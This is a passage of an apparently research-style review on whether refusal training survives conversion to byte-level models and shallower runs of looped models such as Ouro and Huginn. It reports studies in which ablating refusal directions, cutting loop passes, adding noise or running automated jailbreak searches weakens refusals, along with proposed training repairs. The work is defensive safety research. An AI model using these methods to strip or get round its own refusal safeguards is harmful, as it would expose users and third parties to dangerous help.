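Many byte-level models are converted from token-based models, and any refusal training they have may come from the original. Researchers gave one converted model the instruction-following ability of its token-based relative just by adding and subtracting weights. Refusal might transfer the same way, but there seems to be no published refusal or jailbreak test of Bolmo, BLT, H-Net or EvaByte, four of the best-known byte-level models.

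### From bytes to patches and back

UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, uses one byte for an English letter and usually three for a Chinese character. A model that runs its whole network once per byte processes about four times as many positions as an ordinary subword model, whose tokens are words or pieces of words. Many recent designs reduce this computation by grouping bytes into patches inside the model.

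Bolmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in December 2025, is a good example. As *Bolmo* explains, the model first looks up a vector for each byte, and a small local encoder updates each vector using the bytes before it. A boundary predictor then compares the vector e_t of each byte with that of the next byte:

p_t = ½ · (1 − cos(W_q e_{t+1}, W_k e_t))

W_q and W_k are learned matrices, and cos is cosine similarity. If p_t is above a threshold, the patch ends after byte t. Because p_t depends on the next byte, the model can end a patch after "flower" in "flowerbed" but not in "flowers". The vector of a patch's last byte represents the whole patch.

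These patch vectors pass through the global network, a large transformer that does most of the computation. The model adds the network's output for the latest patch to each byte's vector, and a small local decoder uses the sum to predict the next byte and whether a patch ends there.

### Trained on bytes or converted

Some byte-level models are trained on bytes from the start. The model in HKU NLP's *EvaByte* was trained on 1.5 trillion bytes, and Aleph Alpha's *Introducing TFree-HAT 7B* presents one pretrained in English and German. Such models inherit no refusal training, so their developers have to add all of it. Training from scratch also takes a lot of computation. *Byte Language Models* found that byte-level models outperform subword models with the same number of parameters but do worse than them given the same training computation.

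Conversion is cheaper. The 7-billion-parameter Bolmo started as the base version of Olmo 3, a subword model, and its global network consists of Olmo 3's own layers. In the first stage of conversion, the developers froze those layers and trained only the new parts around them. The boundary predictor learned to end patches where Olmo 3's tokenizer would end tokens. The local encoder learned to minimise

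‖M₄(patch vectors) − M₄(token embeddings)‖

where M₄ stands for the first four layers of Olmo 3. In the second stage, they trained the whole model on about 173 billion bytes of text, less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget.

The encoder's objective directly trains for part of the shared-representation assumption by rewarding patches that produce the same internal states as the tokens they replace. The caption objective for image adapters does not require this. In a 1-billion-parameter test model, the patch vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original token embeddings after the first stage, and the boundary predictor agreed with the tokenizer on 99.2% of bytes.

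If the remaining errors were independent, more than half of all 100-byte requests would contain at least one misplaced boundary, which would affect the global network much like an unusual token split. One such split probably matters little, since the refusal failures that Wolf and colleagues measured came from random splits that added dozens of tokens. The second stage could matter more, because it drops the matching objective and lets the states drift.

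Conversion raised Bolmo's average score on character-level tests from 56.0% to 75.1%. Its average score in mathematics fell from 55.3% to 48.9%, but Olmo 3 also fell to 49.8% when the developers trained it further on the same data without converting it. Most of the loss therefore came from the extra training rather than the switch to bytes. Such training could also weaken refusal if developers converted a safety-trained model.

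### Adding post-training by arithmetic

After conversion, Bolmo was still a base model with no post-training. Its developers could have trained it to follow instructions byte by byte, but they used task arithmetic instead. This method treats the effect of post-training as a difference between two sets of weights and adds that difference to a third:

new weights = byte-level weights + (post-trained subword weights − base subword weights)

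Suppose one weight in Olmo 3 is 0.50 before post-training and 0.62 afterwards, a difference of +0.12. If conversion has moved the corresponding weight in Bolmo to 0.47, adding the difference gives 0.47 + 0.12 = 0.59. The developers did this for the weights in the transformer layers that the two models share, with no further training.

A simple approximation shows when this should work. Let θ be the base weights, δ the change from conversion and τ the change from post-training. For small changes, any output f of the network is roughly

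f(θ + δ + τ) ≈ f(θ) + g·δ + g·τ

where g is the gradient of f at θ. The effect of post-training, g·τ, is then the same with or without conversion. With larger changes, the two interact. If conversion had given a weight a different function, adding 0.12 to it could do anything.

The developers tested the result on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions that a program can verify, such as a length limit.

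| Model | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base | 35.4% |
| Olmo 3, post-trained | 66.9% |
| Bolmo, base | 31.1% |
| Bolmo with the weight difference added | 67.4% |

The addition more than doubled Bolmo's score, matching the post-trained original. This is good behavioural evidence that post-training changes to Olmo 3's layers can still work with a different input format, at least when the new encoder has learned to imitate the old tokens.

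### Why the embeddings matter

Task arithmetic can change only weights that exist in both models. Bolmo's local encoder and decoder have no counterparts in Olmo 3, so the addition leaves them unchanged. It therefore works only if the post-trained inner layers still function with the base model's input and output embeddings. *Bolmo* calls this condition embedding resettability. Researchers can test it without a byte-level model by restoring the base embeddings in a post-trained subword model and measuring how much its performance drops.

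Transfer can fail if post-training changed the embeddings and the inner layers together. For example, a model might refuse when the product of one embedding value and one inner weight exceeds 1. In the base model, the product is 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the model answers. Post-training raises both numbers, and the product becomes 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so the model refuses. Resetting the embedding value to 1.0 gives 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the model answers again even though the inner weight keeps its full change.

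Bolmo's developers reset the embeddings of a range of post-trained models. Many of the models still predicted text from an instruction dataset almost as well as before, but some did clearly worse. Larger models tended to be affected slightly less. Models post-trained with reinforcement learning directly from the Olmo 3 base were almost unaffected, probably because this kind of training had changed their weights less. The checkpoint used for Bolmo was one of these, so it was an especially easy case.

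Refusal could be harder to transfer, because developers often teach it with example answers or preference comparisons, which may change the embeddings more. The reset test measured average prediction loss, which could hide damage at the few positions that matter most for refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the markers that follow the user's instruction were left out. If a model learns the meaning of those markers mainly during post-training, restoring the base embeddings could erase much of what it learned about them while barely changing its average loss.

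### Instruction following is not refusal

There is reason to expect refusal to transfer, because ablation and steering show that the middle layers of subword models have a strong causal effect on refusal, and weight addition changes exactly those layers. If Bolmo's patches produce nearly the same states as the original tokens, a harmful request should trigger whatever refusal the added weight difference contains.

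But refusal training may also be more fragile than instruction following. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites evidence that later post-training and distillation weaken safety training. IFEval would not detect such a loss, because it checks whether a model follows instructions such as word limits, and a model can do that while explaining how to break into a house.

The IFEval result is also weak evidence about refusal. The checkpoint was post-trained with reinforcement learning on instruction following, so the weight difference may contain hardly any refusal behavior to transfer. A proper test would transfer the weight difference between a base model and a version of it with safety training.

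Writing in bytes also spreads the start of a refusal over more steps. Many subword models choose between "can" and "cannot" as single tokens, but in a model that predicts one plain byte at a time, "I can help" and "I cannot help" are identical for the first five bytes. A refusal measure based only on the first output symbol, like the margin that Foo and Lee used for speech models, would not capture this choice. It would need to be changed to compare the probabilities of whole opening phrases.

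The order of conversion and post-training could matter too. Weight addition adds post-training after conversion, so the conversion training cannot erode it. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead converted Qwen3.8-27B, which had already been post-trained. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, left the other weights unchanged at first, and then trained the whole language model on bytes without grouping them into patches. For dialogue, they used answers the original model had written.

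When it wrote out its reasoning first, the converted model followed instructions about as well as the original, scoring 88.2% on IFEval compared with 87.8%. Without written reasoning, it scored 76.2%, compared with 81.9% for the original. The researchers cannot say how much of that drop comes from the switch to bytes and how much from the lack of further instruction training.

The losses were larger in languages other than Chinese and English, the only two in the conversion data. In a small test by Zhang and colleagues in 22 languages, the converted model could still copy a sentence exactly in every language, but its own writing broke down in 11 without written reasoning and in nine with it. When asked in Hindi for the capital of India, it answered "Hindi". A model can therefore read the bytes of a language perfectly and still lose abilities it had in that language, and refusal might be one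 of them.

The converted model also ignored a style guide in its system prompt, though the paper does not report whether the original would have followed it. That comparison would be useful because developers often put safety rules in system prompts.

### Robustness to spelling and formatting

Measurements of how byte-level models handle altered text can look like evidence of safety. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 7-billion-parameter models on programming problems that they had altered without changing the meaning, for example by renaming a function, changing the indentation or rewording the description. A model got credit for a problem only if it solved all five variants of an alteration. The last column below is the altered score divided by the original score.

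| Model | Original problems | Altered problems | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword | 32.9% | 14.9% | 45% |
| Byte-level | 26.2% | 18.7% | 71% |
| Mixed training, with tokens | 32.9% | 19.1% | 58% |
| Mixed training, with a neural compressor | 30.5% | 19.8% | 65% |

The byte-level model scored lower on the original problems but did better on the altered ones. It scored lower partly because each model processed the same number of symbols in training, and an average token covers 3.7 bytes, so the subword model trained on far more code. The mixed models trained on 90% of their samples in compressed form and the rest as raw bytes, but received only bytes during the test. They kept most of the byte-level model's robustness and scored higher than it did on the original problems.

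Formatting changes accounted for the largest part of the gap. Extra spaces can change many tokens at once but add only a few bytes. All the models did much worse when the code's syntax changed, so reading bytes helps mainly with superficial changes.

Converted models may not get this benefit at all. Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, turned Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B into byte-level models that use patches. They then asked the models to choose the right continuation of a text with character-level noise, such as missing or repeated letters. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so they measured robustness as

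100 × (noisy accuracy − 25) / (clean accuracy − 25)

with both accuracies in per cent. Conversion lowered the score from 68.3 to 53.4 for Qwen and from 59.7 to 55.4 for Llama. Most of the drop came in the last stage, when the models began to write bytes as well as read them.

Bao and colleagues also found that the boundary predictor had learned to end patches just before spaces. When noise puts a space between every letter, each letter becomes its own patch, much as it might become its own token in a subword model. Bolmo's predictor also learned its boundaries from a tokenizer, so it could have the same weakness. Zheng, Li and colleagues used EvaByte's design, which has no patches, so their results may not apply to Bolmo.

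Byte-level robustness, even where it is real, measures whether a model keeps its abilities when the text changes, not whether it refuses harmful requests. A model that helps with 90% of harmful requests, however they are spelled, is perfectly robust but very unsafe. Understanding garbled text better can even make a model less safe. If a garbled harmful request used to produce a useless answer, a model that understands it will either refuse or give competent help, depending on its safety training.

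Robustness could still help a model that already refuses reliably, because if a misspelled request produces nearly the same internal state as the correct spelling, the model should refuse it too. But Wolf and colleagues showed that training can bring the internal states for two ways of splitting text into tokens much closer without restoring most refusals, so a robustness score cannot replace a count of refusals.

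### How to test whether refusal transfers

A direct test could start with a base subword model, a safety-trained version of it and a byte-level conversion of the base. Researchers would subtract the base model's weights from the safety-trained model's, add the difference to the converted model and compare its refusals with those of the safety-trained original. They should also test the converted model without the addition, because a base model may refuse some requests anyway.

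As a further control, researchers could restore the base embeddings in the safety-trained subword model and test whether it still refuses. If it stops refusing, the problem lies in the embeddings and would arise even without bytes. If it still refuses but the byte-level model does not, the conversion is the more likely cause.

Researchers could take the requests from JailbreakBench, which *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes as measuring refusal of both harmful and clearly harmless prompts. It has only 100 harmful prompts, so a refusal rate of 90% would have a standard error of 3 percentage points, and detecting a small drop would require more prompts. Measuring over-refusal well would also require harmless requests that sound alarming. The judge should have a separate label for incoherent answers, because a looping answer is neither a refusal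 nor help, and 46% of the answers from Zhang, Tong and colleagues' converted model contained repeated passages.

To help explain the result, researchers could train a probe to separate harmful from harmless requests using the safety-trained subword model's states at the end of the prompt, then apply it unchanged to the same layer of the byte-level model. If the probe still works, the byte-level model represents the distinction in the same form. If only a newly trained probe works, the form is different, and the added weights may not be able to use the information.

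A causal test would remove the subword model's refusal direction from the byte-level model, or add it. If removing the direction stops the refusals, the subword model's refusal mechanism has transferred with the weights. If the byte-level model refuses only when the direction is added, its later layers can still produce refusals, but the request does not trigger them. Repeating these tests with misspelled requests, both harmful and harmless, would show whether robustness to misspelling extends to refusal.

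## Looped models whose refusal depends on the number of passes

A looped model applies the same block of layers several times before it chooses each token, and changing the number of passes can change whether it refuses a request, even with the same input and weights. Operators can lower this number to save money without retraining the model. In the most detailed study, a small model run with half the passes retained 89% of its maths accuracy, but its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. Halving the passes made little difference in a larger model, and under deliberate attack, more passes often made models less safe.

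### One block of layers, used several times

Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers and normally runs through them four times, so each token passes through 96 layers' worth of computation. If h_k is the internal state after k passes, f is the repeated block and x is the input, then

h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x)

The model normally chooses the next token from the state after the last pass, but because every pass applies the same function f, the software can also stop early and use the state after an earlier pass. A pass adds nothing to the input sequence, unlike a continuous thought.

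Ouro can stop early because its developers trained the output after every pass. As Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, explain, pretraining minimised the following quantity for each predicted token:

Σ_t p(t) · L_t − β · H(p)

L_t is the prediction loss after pass t, and p(t) is the probability that a small component called the exit gate assigns to stopping there. H(p), weighted by β, is the entropy of those probabilities and discourages the gate from always choosing the last pass. When the model runs, the software adds up p(t) pass by pass and stops once the total reaches a chosen threshold. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, it stops after the second pass.

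Looped models differ in how the prompt reaches the later passes. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) gives Ouro as an example of a carry loop. The prompt's embeddings are the starting state h_0, and the repeated block never receives the prompt again. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, has a re-read loop, which starts from random noise and gives the block the prompt on every pass. Only Huginn's four middle layers repeat, and its developers trained it with a random number of passes that averaged 32.

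### More passes, fewer harmful answers

Zhu and colleagues, who developed Ouro, ran the first safety test. They gave the 1.4- and 2.6-billion-parameter models 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. Harmful answers became rarer as the number of passes rose, even at five to eight passes, although training had used only four. At four passes, the Thinking models, which had extra training in written reasoning, got the worst rating on 0.9% and 0.3% of requests.

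Zhu and colleagues, who developed Ouro-1.4B, also examined the model's internal states on 100 harmful and 100 harmless "How to" questions. Along the main directions of variation, the two groups moved further apart with each pass, and most unsafe answers came from requests near the border between them. The developers suggested that the model answers unsafely when it has difficulty telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and that extra passes make this easier. But later work found that the model can already tell the two groups apart after one pass. A plot of the main directions can miss a distinction that is clear along a direction with less variation.

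### What half the passes preserve

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, studied what an operator loses by running fewer passes than usual. They tested refusal with 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests, and ability with 120 school maths problems. Their main safety measure is the refusal gap, the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero.

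At low depth, looped models often write repetitive, useless text that contains no refusal, and an automatic judge may count it as harmful help. Azizi and colleagues therefore scored only answers that passed a text-quality filter. The filter rejects an answer if more than 25% of its three-word sequences repeat earlier ones, or if more than 2% of its neighbouring word pairs are the same word twice. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column gives the share of answers to harmful requests that passed the filter.

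| Model | Passes | Maths solved | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harmful compliance | Passed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 43.3 | 66.4 | 40.0 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| | 2 | 70.0 | 71.6 | 15.1 | 23.6 | 88.1 |
| | 4 | 78.3 | 88.7 | 15.0 | 7.9 | 92.3 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 30.8 | 30.6 | 17.3 | 62.2 | 37.7 |
| | 2 | 69.2 | 70.5 | 6.2 | 20.5 | 99.2 |
| | 4 | 77.5 | 87.3 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 100.0 |
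| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 51.7 | 59.6 | 13.3 | 34.4 | 96.2 |
| | 2 | 78.3 | 86.2 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 100.0 |
| | 4 | 80.0 | 88.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 100.0 |

Broken text cannot explain the result for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at two passes, because nearly every answer passed the filter. The maths score fell only modestly, so an operator who checked nothing else would miss a fivefold rise in compliance with harmful requests. The exact multiple is less certain, because the 3.8% rate at full depth is based on only about ten harmful answers. From full depth to two passes, compliance rose from 6.8% to 21.0% when the researchers sampled answers at random instead of always taking the likeliest token, and from 2.7% to 16.3% when they used a larger judge.

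The effect depends heavily on model size. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's harmful compliance barely changed at two passes and jumped only at one, where its text was still fluent but its maths accuracy had also dropped by a third. Azizi and colleagues conclude that refusal disappears faster than task ability. At one pass, all three models lost more refusal than task ability, but the difference is statistically clear only in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking.

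The researchers also compared the probabilities each model gave to a refusal and to a sentence that begins to comply, a check that needs no generated text. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the complying sentence a higher probability for 40.5% of harmful requests at full depth and 77.0% at one pass, while its results on harmless requests barely changed. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no such shift in probabilities, although its written answers were far more harmful at one pass.

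### An ordinary model with layers removed

Less computation harms any model, so Azizi and colleagues also removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B, a non-looped model with 28 layers. Removing a quarter or more of them left it unable to solve any maths problems. With two layers removed, it kept 62.5% of its maths accuracy and 89.4% of its refusal gap. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, limited to one pass, kept 39.8% of its maths accuracy and 16.1% of its refusal gap. It lost a larger share of its refusal gap than of its maths accuracy, the reverse of Qwen3-1.7B.

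The filter exaggerates this contrast because the researchers applied it to the safety answers but not to the maths. With two layers removed, 65% of Qwen3's answers to harmful requests were broken and were excluded from the refusal gap, while broken maths answers still counted as wrong. With one layer removed, 98.1% of the answers passed the filter, and Qwen3 kept 86.4% of its accuracy and 97.5% of its refusal gap. Refusal again held up better than accuracy, but the difference is small enough to be chance. In Ouro, the filter makes refusal look more durable than it is, so the finding that refusal fell faster there is conservative.

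Another difference is that Ouro was trained to predict text after every pass, whereas Qwen3 was trained to do so only after its last layer. An ordinary model trained to produce output from several of its layers would be a fairer control and show whether the loop itself makes refusal fragile or whether any early exit does.

### Harm is readable before refusal works

Azizi and colleagues trained a probe on the internal state after each pass to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the probe's AUROC was 0.967 after one pass and 0.986 after four. So the information needed to tell the requests apart is largely present after one pass, even though the model at that depth helps with most harmful requests.

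The refusal direction takes longer to form. The researchers computed it after each pass and measured its cosine similarity to the direction at full depth. After one pass, the similarity was 0.412 in Ouro-1.4B, 0.486 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.842 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

The two-number toy model from the start of this report can reproduce this pattern. Its refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), and it refuses when a request scores above 1.5 along that direction. Suppose that after one pass harmless requests lie at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (2, 0). A probe can separate the two groups perfectly, but the direction from the harmless group to the harmful one has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the refusal direction. Harmful requests therefore score 1.2, and the model does not refuse them. If later passes move them to (2, 1), their score rises to 2.0 and the model refuses.

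In the real models, the full-depth direction already ranks most harmful requests above harmless ones after a single pass (AUROC 0.887 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking), so the signal at that stage may be too weak as well as pointing the wrong way. An unsettled direction also explains the one-pass results better than the two-pass results. After two passes, the direction in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking had a similarity of 0.910 to the full-depth direction, but the model still complied with harmful requests at five times its full-depth rate.

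Interventions provide causal evidence, but it is spread across several models. Removing the refusal direction at full depth lowered Ouro-1.4B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 13%. The rate fell only from 98% to 75% in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95% to 89% in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, so those two models still refused most harmful requests without this direction.

Adding the direction after one pass worked best in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 32% to 91%, and refusal of harmless ones from 49% to 69%. The refusal gap therefore rose from −17 points to +22, compared with only −5 for a random direction of the same length. In the other two models, the added direction raised refusal of both kinds of request by similar amounts. Adding a direction can therefore make the one-pass state produce refusals, as it could with images in adapter-based models, but a fixed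 direction rarely restores the model's ability to distinguish which requests to refuse.

### Letting the depth vary

Ouro's exit gate gives harmful and harmless requests nearly the same number of passes, so it does not provide the protection that extra passes on harmful requests might. At the setting that exits earliest, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking used an average of 2.44 passes on harmful requests and 2.40 on harmless ones, and no setting in any model produced a difference above 0.06.

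The gate did well in one of the three models, although Azizi and colleagues count it as a failed repair. In Ouro-1.4B it kept a refusal gap of 70.3 points while using 46% of the full computation, whereas a fixed number of passes using the same computation would give about 46.6 points. It made almost no difference in the Thinking models. The gate can stop at different depths for different tokens, so in Ouro-1.4B it may have used its extra passes on the few words that determine whether an answer is a refusal, though nobody seems to have checked this.

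Choosing a depth for each request looks promising only when the results are already known. For each request, the researchers picked the smallest number of passes that had produced the right behaviour, which gave Ouro-1.4B a refusal gap of 89.6 points at an average of 1.5 passes. This beats the model's result at full depth, but some of the gain must be luck, because the method chooses the best of four recorded answers. A rule based only on whether each request was harmful did little better than using the same depth for every request.

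### Training refusal at the last pass or at a random one

The more successful repair changes the training. Azizi and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B by training small add-on matrices on 1,200 harmful requests paired with refusals, 600 ordinary instructions and 600 maths problems. In one version, they computed the loss only after the last pass, as in standard training. In another, they computed it after one of the four passes, picked at random for each example. The table gives percentages, except for the refusal gap, which is in percentage points.

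| Training | Passes | Harmful compliance | Harmless refused | Refusal gap | Maths solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 1 | 27.0 | 40.0 | 26.4 | 43.3 |
| | 2 | 23.6 | 15.1 | 56.5 | 70.0 |
| | 4 | 7.9 | 15.0 | 73.7 | 78.3 |
| Loss at last pass | 1 | 0.9 | 86.5 | 11.8 | 31.7 |
| | 2 | 1.2 | 44.9 | 53.9 | 61.7 |
| | 4 | 0.4 | 23.6 | 74.1 | 80.0 |
| Loss at random pass | 1 | 0.8 | 58.5 | 39.9 | 30.0 |
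| | 2 | 1.2 | 27.5 | 70.1 | 66.7 |
| | 4 | 1.5 | 17.6 | 79.7 | 78.3 |

Both versions nearly eliminated harmful help at every depth, but at one pass the standard version did so by also refusing 86.5% of harmless requests. This is probably because every pass uses the same weights, so training the fourth pass to refuse also makes the first pass more likely to refuse. Training can reverse this effect for harmless requests in later passes, but the loss doesn't include the first pass's output, so the refusals there go uncorrected.

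Training at random passes provides that correction, and its advantage over standard training held across three random seeds. At one pass, the refusal gap was between 37 and 52 points with the random-pass loss and between 2 and 12 with the standard loss. The random-pass model is still a poor assistant at one pass, since it refuses more than half of harmless requests and solves fewer maths problems than the released model. It is more practical at two passes, where harmful compliance fell from 23.6% to 1.2%, though over-refusal rose from 15.1% to 27.5%.

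At full depth, maths accuracy was 78.3%, the same as the released model's. Over the three seeds it averaged 75.0%, compared with 78.9% for the standard version. With only 120 problems, this difference could easily be chance, but a small loss of accuracy is possible.

The released Huginn model refuses too little for a useful test, so Azizi and colleagues trained one version with the loss at the last pass and another with the loss at random passes. The last-pass version's harmful compliance was 3.1% at 32 passes and 19.4% at four, while the random-pass version's was at most 4.0% at any depth. But at four passes and above, the random-pass version separated harmful from harmless requests slightly less well, with a refusal gap of 53.2 points at full depth compared with 57.0. At one pass, its gap was only 0.3 points, so it hardly distinguished between the two. Random-pass training mainly reduced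 harmful compliance in Huginn, whereas in Ouro it reduced over-refusal and left compliance about the same.

Huginn's pretraining varied the number of passes at random, as does newer work such as *Learning from Recurrence* (2026). Even so, refusal trained at Huginn's last pass did not carry over to runs with fewer passes. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) introduces a loop whose language modelling holds up better when it runs for fewer or more passes than in training, but this stability on ordinary text may not extend to refusals.

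### Attacks that succeed more often at greater depth

Azizi and colleagues mostly used plain requests. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, tested Ouro with three automated methods that search for wordings to get past refusal. They built attacks against each of the four depths and ran every attack at all four. They also trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO) and their own method, SafeBridge. The table gives percentages for Ouro-1.4B. The first five rows show how often the model gave harmful answers, and the last two show over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look alarming.

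| Version and test | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, plain harmful requests | 25.9 | 39.3 | 26.9 | 24.4 |
| Released, attacks | 29.9 | 48.9 | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| DPO at last pass, attacks | 19.2 | 2.7 | 26.9 | 35.4 |
| DPO averaged over passes, attacks | 19.8 | 3.2 | 26.0 | 38.6 |
| SafeBridge, attacks | 12.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| DPO at last pass, harmless refused | 3.6 | 63.2 | 21.2 | 1.6 |
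| SafeBridge, harmless refused | 5.6 | 51.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

In the released model, attacks succeeded twice as often at four passes as at one. Part of the increase may come from the model writing more coherently with more passes. Wang, Qi and colleagues did not filter out broken text, and Azizi and colleagues found that only 58.5% of this model's one-pass answers to harmful requests were coherent. An unusable answer fails to help an attacker, just as a refusal does. But attack success still rose by 13 points between two passes and three, where coherence changes much less. In Ouro-2.6B, attack success rose from 48.1% at one pass to 70.2% at two and then levelled off.

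The results for plain requests also differ from those of the earlier studies. Harmful answers did not fall steadily with depth, and Ouro-1.4B did almost as well at one pass as at four. The studies used different judges and prompts and treated broken text differently, so it is hard to say which difference is responsible.

After DPO, the model looks safest at two passes, where only 2.7% of attacks succeeded, but it also refused 63.2% of harmless prompts there. This independently supports Azizi and colleagues' finding that training at the last pass can leave a model refusing almost indiscriminately when it runs fewer passes, although their models did so at one pass rather than two.

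The high rates at four passes need a different explanation. Before DPO, the researchers had fine-tuned the model to outline its answer and check the outline for safety before replying. In one of their published examples, the larger model outlines a crime at its fourth pass, then writes that the plan breaks its policy and declines. The classifier counted this as a successful attack. The outline may contain harmful information, but the model still refused. Such cases cannot explain the rise in the released model, which had not had this training.

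SafeBridge reduced the average attack success rate across all attacks and depths from 50.4% to 4.6% in Ouro-1.4B and from 65.7% to 9.9% in Ouro-2.6B. It gives each pass from the second onward its own small set of scaling and shifting vectors, so one pass can change with less effect on the others. It also feeds the state from the second pass directly into later ones. One term in its loss penalises a response whose safety score falls from one pass to the next, much as consistency training penalises different responses to different token splits.

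Those figures probably overstate SafeBridge's protection against a determined attacker, because the researchers tested every version of a model with the same attacks and did not search for new ones against SafeBridge. SafeBridge also raised over-refusal at full depth on a harder set of harmless prompts, from 10.1% in the released Ouro-1.4B to 14.1%.

### Why averaging over passes helped in one study only

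The version of DPO averaged over passes, which Wang, Qi and colleagues call LoopDPO, was no better than ordinary DPO. Over all attacks and depths, the success rate was 21.9% with LoopDPO and 21.1% with DPO in Ouro-1.4B, and about 45% with either in Ouro-2.6B. This seems to contradict the success of training at random passes, since the two approaches are nearly the same. If L_t is the loss after pass t and training picks one of four passes at random, the expected loss is

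E[L_t] = ¼ (L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4)

which is the average that LoopDPO uses. Sampling adds some noise to training but does not change the goal. The explanation is more likely to lie in the loss, the data or the tests.

For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the DPO loss after one pass is

−log σ(β [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)])

where r is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. Only the difference between the answers matters. If the preferred answer gains 10 nats and the rejected one loses 10, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even if both answers are harmful. That was a common case. Of the 73,907 pairs, 44% contained two unsafe answers, 41% contained two safe ones, and only 15% contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one. Azizi and colleagues instead trained directly on refusals, which made up half of their examples.

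SafeBridge adds a penalty for each answer separately:

log(1 + e^(1 − ηβr))

where η is 1 for a safe answer and −1 for an unsafe one. This rewards the model for making an unsafe answer less likely even when it is the preferred one of the pair. In tests that removed one part of SafeBridge at a time, removing this penalty did the most damage, raising average attack success from 4.4% to 20.8%. Removing the vectors specific to each pass raised it to 15.4%. What the loss rewards therefore seems to matter at least as much as how it treats depth.

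Preference training also had little effect overall. The fine-tuned model that both versions started from already had an attack success rate of 23.8%, so there was little improvement for averaging to extend to other passes.

Different tests may explain the rest of the disagreement. In Ouro, the clear benefit of random-pass training was lower over-refusal at shallow depth, but Wang, Qi and colleagues report no over-refusal figures for LoopDPO. Azizi and colleagues also found no advantage on harmful compliance, the measure closest to the one Wang, Qi and colleagues used. With a role-play template not used in training, the worst compliance at any depth was 15.5% with the loss at the last pass and 23.3% with the loss at random passes, compared with 72.1% for the released model.

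So the two studies may not conflict. Training at several depths could teach a model where to stop refusing without making it harder to attack. Researchers could test this by training models with each loss on the same refusal data, applying the loss either at the last pass or at random passes, and measuring attack success and over-refusal at every depth.

### Noise in two kinds of loop

Most of this evidence comes from Ouro, and looped models vary too much for its results to apply automatically to others. Olszowiec and colleagues compared eight models from four families. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, Ouro-2.6B had settled on its final choice for 83% of answer tokens after one pass, Ouro-1.4B for 70% and Huginn for only 31%. After one pass through its small block, Huginn is much earlier in its computation than Ouro, so their safety curves cannot be compared pass by pass.

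After six passes, the internal state had nearly stopped changing for 93% to 96% of tokens in Ouro-2.6B, but for only 10% to 19% in Ouro-1.4B. This fits Azizi and colleagues' finding that the refusal direction forms earlier in the larger model.

Olszowiec and colleagues then added random noise to the state from which each loop starts. When the noise vector was twice as long as the state, Ouro-1.4B still wrote fluently, but its refusal rate on safety prompts fell from 73% to 25%. The researchers examined 73 on-topic answers to requests that the model had refused without noise. Only 12 of them (4% of the 300 safety prompts) followed the harmful request, while 24 answered a harmless misreading of it and 25 began to reason but never reached an answer. When the noise was four times as long as the state, Ouro wrote broken or unrelated text, neither refusing nor helping.

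In the smaller Thinking model, noise instead raised the refusal rate from 15% to 42%. That model usually began with written reasoning and often hit the length limit before it reached a decision. With noise, it tended to skip the reasoning, so more of its refusals probably fit within the limit.

Even noise with fifty times the norm of the starting state barely affected the three models that re-read their input, including Huginn. But this is weak evidence that re-reading protects refusal, because without noise Huginn refused only 7% of the safety prompts and the other two about 1%.

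The noise also damaged Ouro's prompt but not Huginn's. Ouro's starting state is the prompt itself, whereas Huginn's is already random, and Huginn receives a clean copy of the prompt on every pass. A closer comparison would add noise to that copy in a version of Huginn trained to refuse, such as Azizi and colleagues' own.

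## Models that reason in vectors instead of words

A looped model does extra computation between words but can still write out its reasoning, whereas a continuous-thought model replaces the written steps with vectors. The effect on safety depends on how much refusal relies on written reasoning. In ordinary reasoning models, whether the model will refuse is often predictable before it writes the first word of its reasoning. The written reasoning still determines the outcome in some cases, though not reliably in favour of safety. Almost nobody has measured how replacing it with vectors affects refusal.

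### Replacing written steps in stages

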